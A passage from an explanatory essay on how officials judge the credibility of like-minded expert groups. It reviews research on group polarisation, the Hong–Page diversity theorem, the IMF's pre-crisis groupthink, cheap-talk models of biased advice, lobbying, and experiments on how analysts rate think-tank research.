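A group's members may also agree because the evidence is good. Nearly every lung specialist believes that smoking causes cancer, so a clinic that hired only those who did would turn away almost nobody. The official's confidence in that claim comes from the agreement of the whole profession, which the clinic's hiring did not create.

She could tell the difference if she knew how many people the group rejected. Suppose the institute reports that it interviewed eleven experts to fill its ten places and turned one away for doubting the ban. Ten endorsements and one doubter together multiply her odds by about 135 and raise her confidence to 97%. If the institute had used the same hiring rule and hired the same ten people, but turned away eight doubters, the endorsements and doubts would almost cancel out, and her confidence would be back at 21%.

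Groups rarely publish such figures, and even published figures would be imperfect because doubters may not apply. An official can instead ask qualified people who have no connection with the group. If most of them agree with the group, the official has lost little information through screening.

### Whether uniform groups make more mistakes

So far, the official has assumed that people judge as well inside a uniform group as they would alone. If they judge worse, the official should give even less weight to their agreement, and perhaps less to their research too.

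In *Biased information search in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues (2000) asked groups to make a preliminary choice, such as which of two countries to invest in, and then to choose which further articles to read. A one-sentence summary of each article made clear which option it supported. The more members had favoured the same option before the discussion, the more strongly the group preferred articles that backed it. Managers showed the same pattern in a second experiment.

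The third experiment compared each group's requests with what its members would have requested individually. Uniform groups were more one-sided than their members' individual requests would predict, and mixed groups were less one-sided. Talking to people who agreed with them made members more committed and confident, which accounted for the effect.

*Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that was even closer to conclusion screening, because the researchers asked people for their opinions first and then grouped those who agreed. At a German naval college, 44 groups of three trainee sergeants discussed whether Germany should have a professional army. The groups could choose from five articles on each side, and on average they requested 2.3 that supported their view and 0.9 that opposed it. They favored supporting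 articles even when they expected to have to refute opposing arguments, although the opposing articles would have been more useful for that.

Students in 41 similar groups were less stubborn. Those who expected to justify their decision preferred supporting articles, but those who expected to refute counterarguments showed no clear preference. A further experiment suggested that confidence was the explanation. Moderately confident groups adapted their reading to the task, while highly confident groups looked for support whatever the task. A uniform group that expects hard questions from a sceptical ministry may therefore prepare well, unless it is already sure it is right.

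A group that reads one-sidedly can still be right if it started with the right answer. To study the decisions themselves, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem with four candidates. They divided the information so that members could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. Groups whose members all began by preferring an inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one, and disagreement at the start improved decisions. But the experimenters had arranged for the uniform groups to start out wrong, so the study measured how well groups recover from a mistake, not how often they make one.

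The groups were also small, and their members' careers didn't depend on the answer. The experimenters measured how the groups behaved, not whether outsiders trusted them. An official who knew the results would have reason to ask a uniform group what opposing evidence it had read, but the experiments don't show that officials think this way.

### The diversity theorem

People who argue that mixed groups perform better often cite a simulation that Hong and Page (2004) describe in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Its "problem solvers" are simple search rules that look for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one, four and eleven places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three is higher. When one member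 of a team gets stuck, the next continues from there.

With steps of up to 20 places, there are 6,840 possible rules. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best rules reached an average value of 93.5, while teams of ten random rules reached 96.1. The best rules tended to resemble each other, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It applies when no solver always finds the best point, when every other point can be improved by at least one solver, and when one solver is better than all the rest. Under these conditions, a large enough team drawn at random from a still larger pool will outperform a team of the same size made up of the pool's best individuals.

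The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the condition that no two points have the same value, and it depends on unlimited copies of each solver. She illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six. Ten thousand rolls will produce well over fifty copies of the best solver, so a team of the "best fifty" is that solver repeated fifty times. The random team wins because it contains the best solver and the five others. Real job applicants are not duplicated in this way, so an employer choosing among them can conclude nothing from this result.

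Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result as Hong and Page. But the teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, notes that other researchers published replies to Thompson, many of them about the simulation. He sides with her and proves a rival theorem in which ability outweighs diversity once nobody can be copied, though he still regards diversity as one important factor among others. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports a replication of the models, similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when.

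Even if the theorem were sound, it would be a weak argument against screening for values. Romaniega lists among its assumptions that all solvers rank the possible solutions the same way, which amounts to assuming that they share values. They differ only in how they search. At most, the theorem would support hiring people who want the same thing but have different methods or causal beliefs. It also has no bearing on credibility, because the model includes no outsider who has to decide whether to believe the team.

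### The IMF before the financial crisis

A uniform group of experts made a serious mistake at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and warns governments about risks. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that the Fund gave few clear warnings from 2004 to 2007. Iceland's banks had grown from about 100% of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000%, yet in 2007 the Fund's staff still described Iceland's medium-term prospects as "enviable". One member of the Fund's board remarked that Iceland was essentially functioning like a hedge fund, but this did not change the staff's work.

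The Independent Evaluation Office blamed a "high degree of groupthink", among other causes. It described the staff as a cohesive group of macroeconomists who mostly believed that market discipline and self-regulation would prevent serious trouble in financial institutions. Staff reports rarely mentioned outside analysts who were warning about the risks. Several senior staff members told the evaluators that voicing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career".

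The evaluators also found that IMF staff were reluctant to challenge the American and British authorities, who had better access to banking data and employed many highly qualified economists. This made the Fund something like Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. A finance minister elsewhere who heard both Washington and the IMF call American banks sound might have thought she had two independent opinions, but the IMF's view added little to Washington's.

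The IMF's staff (2011) accepted that the Fund had failed to warn of the crisis, but disputed the evaluators' explanation of groupthink, which they called "as much a description as an explanation". They argued that most financial experts from a wide range of countries and backgrounds had also missed the crisis, and that the few people whom the evaluators credited with foresight were themselves macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. The staff also said that they had considered contrary views but misjudged them, and that missing data had hampered them more than the evaluators acknowledged.

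If varied experts outside the Fund made the same mistake, uniformity inside it can't be the whole explanation. The evaluators said that the relative importance of the causes was a matter of subjective judgment, and they couldn't compare the IMF with a more varied version of itself. Much of what they described was conformity among existing staff rather than screening during hiring. More varied recruits might have learned to keep quiet for the same reasons.

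The evaluation explains an error, but a group's standing doesn't depend only on whether it is right. Another evaluation by the same office, on the Fund's research, is more relevant to credibility. According to *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011), a Duck of Minerva blog post, academics and national authorities told the evaluators that the Fund's research reached "predetermined" conclusions. They had some grounds for thinking so, since most of the staff who responded to a survey for that evaluation said that their research and conclusions had to be in line with the IMF's views.

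## Why governments listen to advisers who share their aims

An official can be sure that an adviser knows the answer and still doubt what he says, because he may exaggerate if his aims differ from hers. Colleagues who share his aims have the same reason to exaggerate, so asking them won't help.

The standard analysis of this problem is *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Crawford and Sobel. In their model, a well-informed adviser sends a message to a decision-maker who can't check it. The adviser reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and his reports become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

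### Advice that nobody can check

Suppose a health minister has to decide how strictly to regulate flavoured cigarettes, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 1 (a total ban). The best level from her point of view, θ, depends on facts that only the institute advising her knows. Before hearing from it, she thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If she chooses level a, her loss is (a − θ)², so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size. The institute wants rules stricter than θ by a fixed amount b, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². Both sides know b.

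If b is 0.1 and the minister believes any figure she hears, the institute will report 0.5 when θ is 0.4 and get the policy it wants. But she knows about b, so she will subtract 0.1. The institute will then report 0.6, she will subtract 0.2, and so on, which makes exact figures useless.

The minister can still rely on advice given in rough categories. Suppose the institute says only "light rules" or "strict rules", and the minister takes "light" to mean that θ is below 0.3. Her best choices are then the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. When θ is 0.2, the institute would like a level of 0.3, so it truthfully says "light" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. When θ is exactly 0.3, it wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two choices, so it is indifferent between them.

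Every boundary between ranges has to sit at such a point of indifference. In Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course, this condition leads to a rule that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length L, then N ranges have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which has to equal 1. L must be greater than zero, so the institute can send N distinct messages only if

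2N(N − 1)b < 1

The table shows this for three values of b. The last column gives the minister's expected loss as a share of the expected loss without advice.

| b | Messages | Ranges | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 100% |

When b is 0.25, the single remaining message covers the whole scale, so the minister learns nothing from it.

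The institute loses from this too. When b is 0.1, its expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the minister could rely on it to report θ exactly. The institute would gain by binding itself to tell the truth, but in the model it has no way to do so.

Shared aims make informative advice possible but don't guarantee it. Even when their aims match exactly (b is zero), the minister might ignore everything the institute says, and the institute would then have no reason to say anything useful. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to assume that the two sides settle on the most informative arrangement available, and Wolitzky describes later work that gives this assumption some formal support.

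The model also covers only claims that a government cannot verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists use other models for verifiable information, which an adviser can withhold but not falsify.

### When the government changes

In politics, b is the distance between the adviser's aims and the government's, so an election can change it overnight. Suppose the institute's staff all want rules 0.05 stricter than the minister does. She can learn a lot from them. Her successor would set the rules 0.2 laxer than she would on the same facts. The distance is now 0.25, and he has no reason to believe anything the institute tells him. Its staff know as much as before, and he may be as keen as she was to get the facts right.

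Value screening makes such a sudden loss more likely because it leaves the staff with similar aims. If the institute had employed people with a wider range of aims, one of them would probably have had aims close enough to the new minister's to be useful to him.

A new leader may even do better without her best-informed advisers, according to Migrow, Park and Squintani's *The Choice of Political Advisors* (2025). In their model, a leader can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed adviser whose aims are further from hers, or both. She consults both if their aims are close enough to hers. As the better-informed adviser's aims move away from hers, she first drops the loyal one, because advisers have more reason to exaggerate when there are two of them. A lone adviser's report moves the decision a long way, so if he exaggerates he may overshoot his own target. A second adviser reduces the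 effect of each report, which makes exaggerating less risky. If everyone's information were equally good, a lone adviser would be honest up to a bias of 0.125, but each of two advisers would be honest only up to 0.1. Once the better-informed adviser's aims are too distant for him to be honest even on his own, the leader drops him and goes back to the loyal one.

Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, consider advisers who want exactly what the decision-maker wants but start with different opinions about the facts. The more an adviser disagrees with her, the harder he will work to find evidence, but the less of it he will reveal. On balance she does best with an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little. A minister who cares about teenage smoking should therefore want an institute that shares her concern but not all her beliefs about why teenagers smoke.

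A minister also has to watch for her own influence on the advice she receives. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) shows that information provided to a sufficiently biased policymaker will take on that policymaker's bias. If she trusts an institute because it agrees with her, she could become more confident without being better informed.

### Advice against type

A biased adviser can be very persuasive when he recommends the opposite of what people expect. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker may have good reason to seek out advice that leans her way, even if it is no easier to get or more pleasant to hear than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy. If an adviser who usually favours a course of action opposes it, he alerts the leader to a danger in a way a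 neutral adviser couldn't.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, build on Calvert with a model that makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the net benefit of a project is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the minister values the project by an extra 0.6 for reasons of her own. An adviser who places the same extra value on it will advise against it only if the benefit is below −0.6. If he does, she can infer that the benefit is about −0.8 on average, which outweighs her extra 0.6, so she cancels the project.

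A neutral adviser would say "no" whenever the project's benefit was below zero. The average benefit in those cases would be −0.5, which is not low enough to stop her. Since she would also go ahead if he said "yes", she has no reason to ask him. Only the enthusiast's "no" could change her mind, though he says it just one time in five.

The enthusiast's "yes" is worth much less, because it raises the expected benefit from zero to only 0.2, whereas a neutral adviser's "yes" would raise it to 0.5. This matters if the minister also needs the support of a sceptical parliament. Suppose the member with the deciding vote values the project at 0.3 less than its net benefit. A neutral adviser's "yes" would persuade him, but the enthusiast's wouldn't. Letterie and Swank conclude that such a minister may have to choose an adviser closer to parliament's views than she would choose for her own information.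 An institute that shares a minister's aims can therefore be very useful to her in private but of little help in a parliamentary debate.

An institute that screens only for values can gain credibility by giving advice that people wouldn't expect from it. If its staff want fewer teenagers to smoke but report that a menthol ban wouldn't help, even a minister who distrusts them should take notice. An institute that screens for conclusions can't gain credibility this way, because it turns away anyone who might give that advice.

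### A second opinion

A minister who doubts one adviser could ask another. In *A model of expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan examine a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. She never gains by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions. In the second case, a debate in which each expert can rebut the other may even reveal the whole truth.

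An expert who wants strict rules won't correct a colleague who overstates the case for them, but an expert who wants lax rules will. In Krishna and Morgan's model, both experts know the answer, so the only problem is whether they will reveal it. Real experts also make honest mistakes, which like-minded colleagues can still catch.

Opposing advisers are most useful when neither is an extremist. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu 2017) allows for some error in what the advisers observe. Full revelation then becomes impossible, but the decision-maker still does well to consult advisers with small and opposite biases. By this logic, our minister should ask one person who wants slightly stricter rules than she does and another who wants slightly laxer ones, but a policy community that screens for values can supply only one of them.

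A policy community screened for shared worldview may still have something to offer a minister with very different aims, because an adviser can be credible when he compares options even if nobody would believe his general enthusiasm. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller just wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing if the seller praises both. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and revealing it raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, which benefits them both.

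Similarly, an institute that always wants more tobacco control might be believable on whether plain packaging would work better than higher taxes. Wolitzky is unsure how robust such results are, because even a slight preference for one option could determine what the adviser says. An institute founded to ban flavours, for example, would have a stronger preference than that.

### Help for allies

Lobbyists in the United States mostly lobby politicians who already agree with them. If lobbying were persuasion, they should spend most of their time on undecided politicians. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, propose that lobbyists are usually trying to help their allies do more, rather than to change anyone's mind.

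A legislator cares about more issues than she and her staff have time for. A lobbyist who specialises in one of them can give her policy analysis, information about which colleagues are wavering, and help with tasks such as drafting speeches. This lets her get more done on that issue without changing her opinions.

Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, in which the recipient has to contribute something too. If a lobbyist gives a legislator material for a speech she had already decided to make, the legislator can spend the time she saves on other issues. More often, the lobbyist's help is useful only if the legislator's office works on the issue too. For example, she might like an idea for an amendment and have an assistant set aside other work to develop it with the lobbyist. Her effort then shifts towards the lobbyist's issue and away from others.

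This account explains why legislators give so much access to think tanks and campaign groups that have no money or votes to offer. It also fits the weakness of the evidence that lobbyists buy votes. Hall and Deardorff cite a careful study which found that American farm groups increased their contributions by only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, and by $130 in 1990. They remark that these would be very low prices for legislators' votes.

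They do expect lobbyists to try persuasion when a legislator has no strong view, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, but they think these three conditions rarely occur together.

If they are right, a group can have influence without changing anyone's beliefs. A senator who already wants a flavour ban might get one passed because the institute's staff drafted it, while the ban's opponents still distrust everything the institute publishes. A shared worldview helps with this kind of work because the senator can leave details to people who want what she wants.

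The group's influence then depends on how much power its allies have. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to favour the allies who can achieve most, such as committee leaders and members of the majority party. If the senator's party loses its majority, the same help from the institute may achieve much less.

The evidence for this theory is mostly indirect. Hall and Deardorff designed it to explain patterns that other researchers had already found, so lobbyists' focus on their allies isn't an independent test of it. They left their newer predictions, such as that lobbying makes allies work harder on an issue, for others to test.

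### Shared beliefs and IMF loans

*Playing Favorites* (2014), by the political scientist Stephen Nelson, offers more direct evidence that officials favour people who think as they do. The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions to the loans. Nelson argues that it gives better terms to governments whose economic policymakers share its staff's beliefs.

Nelson describes the Fund's culture as "neoliberal" and assumes that it stayed the same from 1980 to 2000, the period he studied. He couldn't ask borrowing governments' policymakers what they had believed, so he inferred it from the biographies of more than 2,000 of them in 90 developing countries. He used these to estimate what proportion of each government's top economic officials were neoliberals, then compared this with the terms of 486 loan programmes.

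Governments with a higher proportion of neoliberals received relatively larger IMF loans with fewer conditions. The IMF also enforced those conditions less strictly. Nelson measured enforcement by waivers, which let a country keep drawing money after it has missed a binding condition.

Here the Fund is in the official's position, and the borrowers are trying to persuade it. Its staff may have found promises of reform more believable when they came from people who seemed to want the reforms anyway, which would be an effect of credibility, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Or the staff may have been helping allies who faced opposition at home, much as Hall and Deardorff's lobbyists do. Either could lead to larger loans and more waivers.

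Other explanations don't depend on shared beliefs. Political scientists have found that the interests of the Fund's powerful member states affect its lending, and a government on good terms with Washington might also be more likely to appoint American-trained economists. Economists with the same background as the Fund's staff might be better negotiators. A government that already planned to cut its deficit would need fewer conditions. Finance ministers who expect to need a loan may appoint people the Fund will like. Statistical controls can account for some of these possibilities, but a biography can't fully separate what someone believes from how well trained or well connected they are.

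Later work casts doubt on whether the Fund has a single set of beliefs to share. Lang (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, argues that individual staff members' ideological biases shape their decisions. If so, a borrower's terms could depend on which staff member handled its case.

### Officials have to guess an adviser's aims

Nelson had to infer people's beliefs from their careers, and officials usually have to judge advisers by similarly indirect evidence. In Crawford and Sobel's model, both sides know b, the gap between their aims. A minister has to estimate it from an institute's funder, its director's former employer or the movement its staff belong to, and she will act on her estimate even if it is wrong.

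A minister can lose a lot by overestimating how far an adviser's aims differ from hers. If she thinks b is 0.25 when it is really 0.05, she will ignore advice that could have cut her expected loss by 81%.

Mistaken trust is sometimes harmless. Suppose she thinks b is 0.05 when it is really 0.25, and the institute takes advantage of this. It will exaggerate, but it won't call for the strictest rules when the facts favour very light ones. Her expected loss will be 41% lower than with no advice. If b is really 0.6, however, the institute will call for the strictest rules whatever the facts, and her expected loss will be 65% higher than with no advice.

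Hall and Deardorff think legislators can usually tell what a group wants, because most groups have publicly committed themselves in testimony, reports and press releases. They add that lying can ruin a lobbyist. But a minister relying on an institute's word needs to know whether it would drop its position on a flavour ban if the evidence changed, and its public statements don't show that.

An official could look at a policy community's record, as Goldman suggested. Pavesi (2017) models a decision-maker who uses an expert's record to judge both integrity and ability. But the official will have little record to go on if the advice concerns a danger that may not appear for decades.

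Migrow and colleagues consider a leader who can consult a loyal adviser and a better-informed one whose aims she is unsure of. As it becomes more likely that the better-informed adviser's aims are close to hers, she may go from consulting him alone to consulting both. They also observe that experts often keep their political views private to protect their credibility. This is harder for an expert whose employer has a reputation for hiring people with a particular worldview, because officials who know where he works will think they know his views.

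## How officials rate sources they see as ideological

If the economists' models are right, officials will discount research from a group whose aims differ from theirs, even when the research is sound. The political scientist Carey Doberstein tested a similar idea by giving Canadian government analysts the same research under different authors' names.

### Switching the author's name

The analysts worked for the provincial government of British Columbia, where their job included reading outside research and briefing senior officials and elected politicians. Doberstein ran one experiment on the minimum wage and another on income splitting, which lets a couple reduce their tax by shifting income from the higher earner to the lower. The analysts read excerpts of work by academics, think tanks and advocacy groups that do research, he explains in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* They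 rated each excerpt very credible, somewhat credible, somewhat not credible or not credible at all.

Half of the analysts saw the real authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein randomly switched the names but kept the text the same. If the analysts had judged only the text, both groups would have given each excerpt about the same average rating.

One excerpt came from a report on British Columbia's minimum wage by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank. Under the institute's name, it received the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage excerpts. When analysts thought that University of Toronto academics had written it, their odds of choosing a higher credibility category nearly quadrupled. An analyst with a 50% chance of rating the excerpt at least "somewhat credible" under the Fraser Institute's name would have had a nearly 80% chance of doing so under the university's.

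A left-leaning think tank's name also lowered ratings. Analysts rated a 2012 paper by University of Toronto economists very highly when they knew who had written it. When the same text appeared under the name of the think tank, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%, to about a third of what they had been. That would turn a 50% chance into about 24%. The penalty looks similar in size to the Fraser Institute's, whose text had its odds multiplied by almost four under the university's name, though the two penalties come from different texts.

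Overall, the analysts found academics the most credible, followed by think tanks and then advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress, which represents unions, and the Canadian Federation of Independent Business.

Doberstein then repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016). In *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016), he reports results for 701 analysts in four provincial governments on the same two topics, and describes a "credibility bonus" for academic research and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups, regardless of the content of their research. The published replication, *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), used a larger sample than the original and randomised more of the procedure. It confirmed the original findings, including that analysts find sources much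 less credible when they see them as more ideological.

Replacing a university's name with a think tank's changes more than the source's apparent ideology, because academics usually have to get their work past journal reviewers and think tank researchers often don't. If analysts objected only to the lack of peer review, they would mark down a think tank with no obvious leaning as much as the Fraser Institute. The lower ratings for more ideological sources suggest that the leaning itself counts against them.

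### Whether the analysts were right to do it

Doberstein thinks most think tank reports are fundamentally advocacy, so he finds it sensible for analysts to treat them with caution. But he suspects that analysts rely too heavily on the source's name and ignore the report's evidence and argument. He also thinks they give academics a "free pass", even though academics have biases too and can leave contradictory results unpublished.

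The analysts had some reason to consider the think tank's name. If a think tank would oppose a higher minimum wage whatever the facts were, its opposition is not evidence against the policy, and anyone reading a short excerpt has to take much of it on trust. But the excerpt does contain some evidence and reasoning, and analysts who rely heavily on the name probably give these too little weight.

The experiments' results may not apply to other officials or topics. The participants were career analysts in Canadian provinces, and ministers or their political staff might react differently. Both topics were economic issues on which the left and right have familiar positions, so an analyst could guess what each think tank would say before reading its work. A think tank's name might matter less on a question with no obvious left-wing or right-wing answer.

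Doberstein also measured only analysts' ratings, not their decisions. An analyst could rate a report "not credible at all" and still brief the minister on it because the opposition is about to quote it in parliament, or rate a university paper highly and never mention it.

Randomly switching names may also have attached a think tank's name to a conclusion it would never have published. Calvert argues that advice carries more weight when it goes against the adviser's known leanings, so readers should find such a report unusually persuasive. An experiment that recorded whether each conclusion suited its supposed author could test whether analysts reason this way or simply rate reports lower because of the name.

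### Officials who work for politicians

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson praised the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, for its "painstaking research" and "objective writing". In 1994 Newt Gingrich, soon to be Speaker of the House of Representatives, praised the conservative Heritage Foundation for its "tremendous impact" in the "war of ideas". Rich (2004) opens *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* with these tributes because they imply different ideas of what a think tank is for, with Johnson describing a credible source and Gingrich an influential one.

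*Political Credibility*, a chapter by the political scientist Andrew Rich, examines how congressional staff and journalists perceived think tanks, which often try to reach both groups. In surveys from 1997, they rated think tanks for ideology and credibility, and separately for influence.

Rich also conducted 135 in-depth interviews with people at think tanks and at the organisations that use or fund their work. He concluded that the known ideological leanings of many think tanks, especially newer ones that promote themselves aggressively, had made experts in general less credible to public officials. If he is right, even a group that recruits widely could lose credibility because officials have grown used to experts with known ideological leanings.

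Officials had more such experts to deal with. The number of American think tanks grew from fewer than 70 in 1970 to more than 300 around the turn of the century, and Rich writes that their work often represents "pre-formed points of view". Think tanks were also visible in the press. In the first four months of 2002, as Congress prepared to renew its 1996 welfare reforms, the *Washington Post* referred to four think tanks twelve times in its coverage of welfare reform. It referred to Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin twice in total, although all four had well-known scholars of the subject.

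Rich's survey is almost thirty years old, and it measured opinions. More recent research looks at what Congress and think tanks cite. Furnas and colleagues studied 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. They matched 424,199 references in these documents to a database of scientific papers. They also surveyed political elites and found a wide partisan gap in trust in scientists.

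Documents from Democratic-controlled congressional committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Committees that passed from Republican to Democratic control cited scientific papers 196 more times, on average, in the two-year Congress that followed. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

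The two sides also often cited different papers. Both parties had cited 31.1% of the papers with at least two citations in committee documents, while Furnas and colleagues would have expected 58.7% if party made no difference to which papers each side cited. For think tanks, the figures were 20.5% and 50.6%.

Differences in what the parties work on explain only part of the gap, because it persisted in documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair on the minimum wage, the left-of-centre Urban Institute cited several papers on how a minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute cited papers almost entirely on jobs. Of the 62 papers cited in the pair, one appeared in both documents.

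Distrust of scientists may be one reason Republicans cite science less than Democrats do. In the survey, 44.1% of Democrats completely trusted scientists to create unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 9.9% of Republicans. Furnas and colleagues also suggest that Democrats may have more to cite, because most American scientists who vote are Democrats and may tend to study questions that interest left-of-centre policymakers. The parties may also cite different papers because they hold different positions. Furnas and colleagues found little support for the idea that Republicans cite less science because they use hearings more for partisan messaging.

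### Committees cite their own side's think tanks

Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, come closer to showing how partisan officials treat ideological sources. They examined whether 33,336 House and 15,816 Senate committee documents cited left-leaning, right-leaning or non-ideological think tanks. Committees relied more on left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and more on right-leaning ones under Republican control. The pattern was clearer in the House, where Democratic majorities were also less likely to cite right-leaning think tanks.

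Doberstein's analysts marked down think tanks on both sides, whereas congressional committees seem to prefer those on their own side. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying offers one explanation, which is that a committee can use an ally's work to save time without finding it more believable than anyone else's. In the Niskanen Center's *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, the political scientist E. J. Fagan similarly says that most think tanks see acting as "surrogate staff" for policymakers as their best route to influence.

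Citations are also an imperfect measure of whom officials believe. Most of the hearing documents that Furnas and colleagues studied consist of transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements. A think tank's report can therefore appear in a committee's documents because a witness cited it, and the majority party has a large say in who testifies. Some of the partisan pattern may thus reflect who gets access, and committee members may not have believed or even read the report.

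Think tanks treat each other similarly. Kim and colleagues found that left-leaning think tanks cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited each other more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The division has grown over the past two decades, mainly because left-leaning think tanks increasingly cite their own side. An official who sees several think tanks cite the same finding could easily overestimate how many independent sources support it.

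Citing research that both parties use may help a think tank reach a wider audience. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that only 6.7% of papers with at least two citations in congressional or think tank documents had citations from both sides. Think tank documents that cited any of the papers cited by both sides received 36.9% more citations from other policy documents than those that cited only one side's science. The advantage was 65.0% for right-of-centre think tanks and 25.6% for left-of-centre ones.

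These figures adjust for topic, year and the amount of science a document cites, but they are still correlations. A careful researcher may be more likely both to find widely respected papers and to write something worth citing. The opportunity to cite research that both sides use also varies by subject. Such research is fairly common on taxation and health care costs but scarce on race and inequality. In computer science it appears at about a fifth to a quarter of the rate expected if party made no difference.

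### Research without a party label

Officials can respond readily to research from a source with no obvious political side. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with local governments in Brazil. The researchers worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association that trains and advises mayors.

In the first experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. Each then had the chance to learn the result of a randomised trial of such a programme in exchange for tickets in a lottery to win a trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36.

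Officials who saw the result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further if the trial was large. It made no difference whether the trial took place in a rich or poor country. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials interpreted the results to suit what they already believed, although the test wasn't very precise.

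The second experiment, unlike Doberstein's, measured decisions. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited about half of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. Several trials had shown that these letters, which are cheap and simple to send, get more people to pay. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their governments were sending the letters. In the group without invitations, 32% were sending them. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

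Research can therefore change what a government does, at least when the policy is cheap and has no strong opponents. But every mayor who attended heard from the same trusted association and from researchers at well-known universities, so the experiment can't show how much the source mattered. Hjort and colleagues note that mayors might have reacted differently to a local think tank, and leave the credibility of different sources to future research. They also acknowledge that a recommendation to send letters, without any research behind it, might have worked as well.

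Officials also notice things about a source other than its ideology. In *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, Hawkins describes a trial in Peru that tested ways of getting more than 2,000 government officials interested in a website summarising over 400 studies. Officials responded far better to messages from American students than from Peruvian students, although both offered the same research. The messenger's gender made no difference, and neither did telling officials that others were interested.

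### Secondary evidence from the public

Two experiments on the public measured both the participants' politics and the source's, so they show which participants penalise which sources. They are only secondary evidence here, since officials may behave differently.

In *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?*, Jacobsen recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They chose between pairs of policies, such as a carbon tax and a biofuel standard. All but a control group also read that research had found one of the two more cost-effective. Jacobsen randomly described the organisation behind the research as nonpartisan, liberal or conservative.

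Without research, people chose the more cost-effective policy 43% of the time. Nonpartisan research raised this by 12 percentage points, liberal research by 6 and conservative research by 4. People tended to respond to an organisation that shared their ideology and to ignore one that didn't.

That pattern alone could account for most of the difference. If half the participants respond fully to an organisation and the other half ignore it, its average effect falls from 12 points to 6. However, moderates had the strongest preference for nonpartisan research, so a source that looks ideological may put them off too.

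The other experiment tested what happens when a respected scientific source takes a political side. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told a random selection of Americans about the endorsement. The news greatly reduced Donald Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and their requests for its articles on how well COVID-19 vaccines work. It also lowered their trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust in the journal and in scientists rose only slightly, and most of the estimated increases weren't statistically significant.

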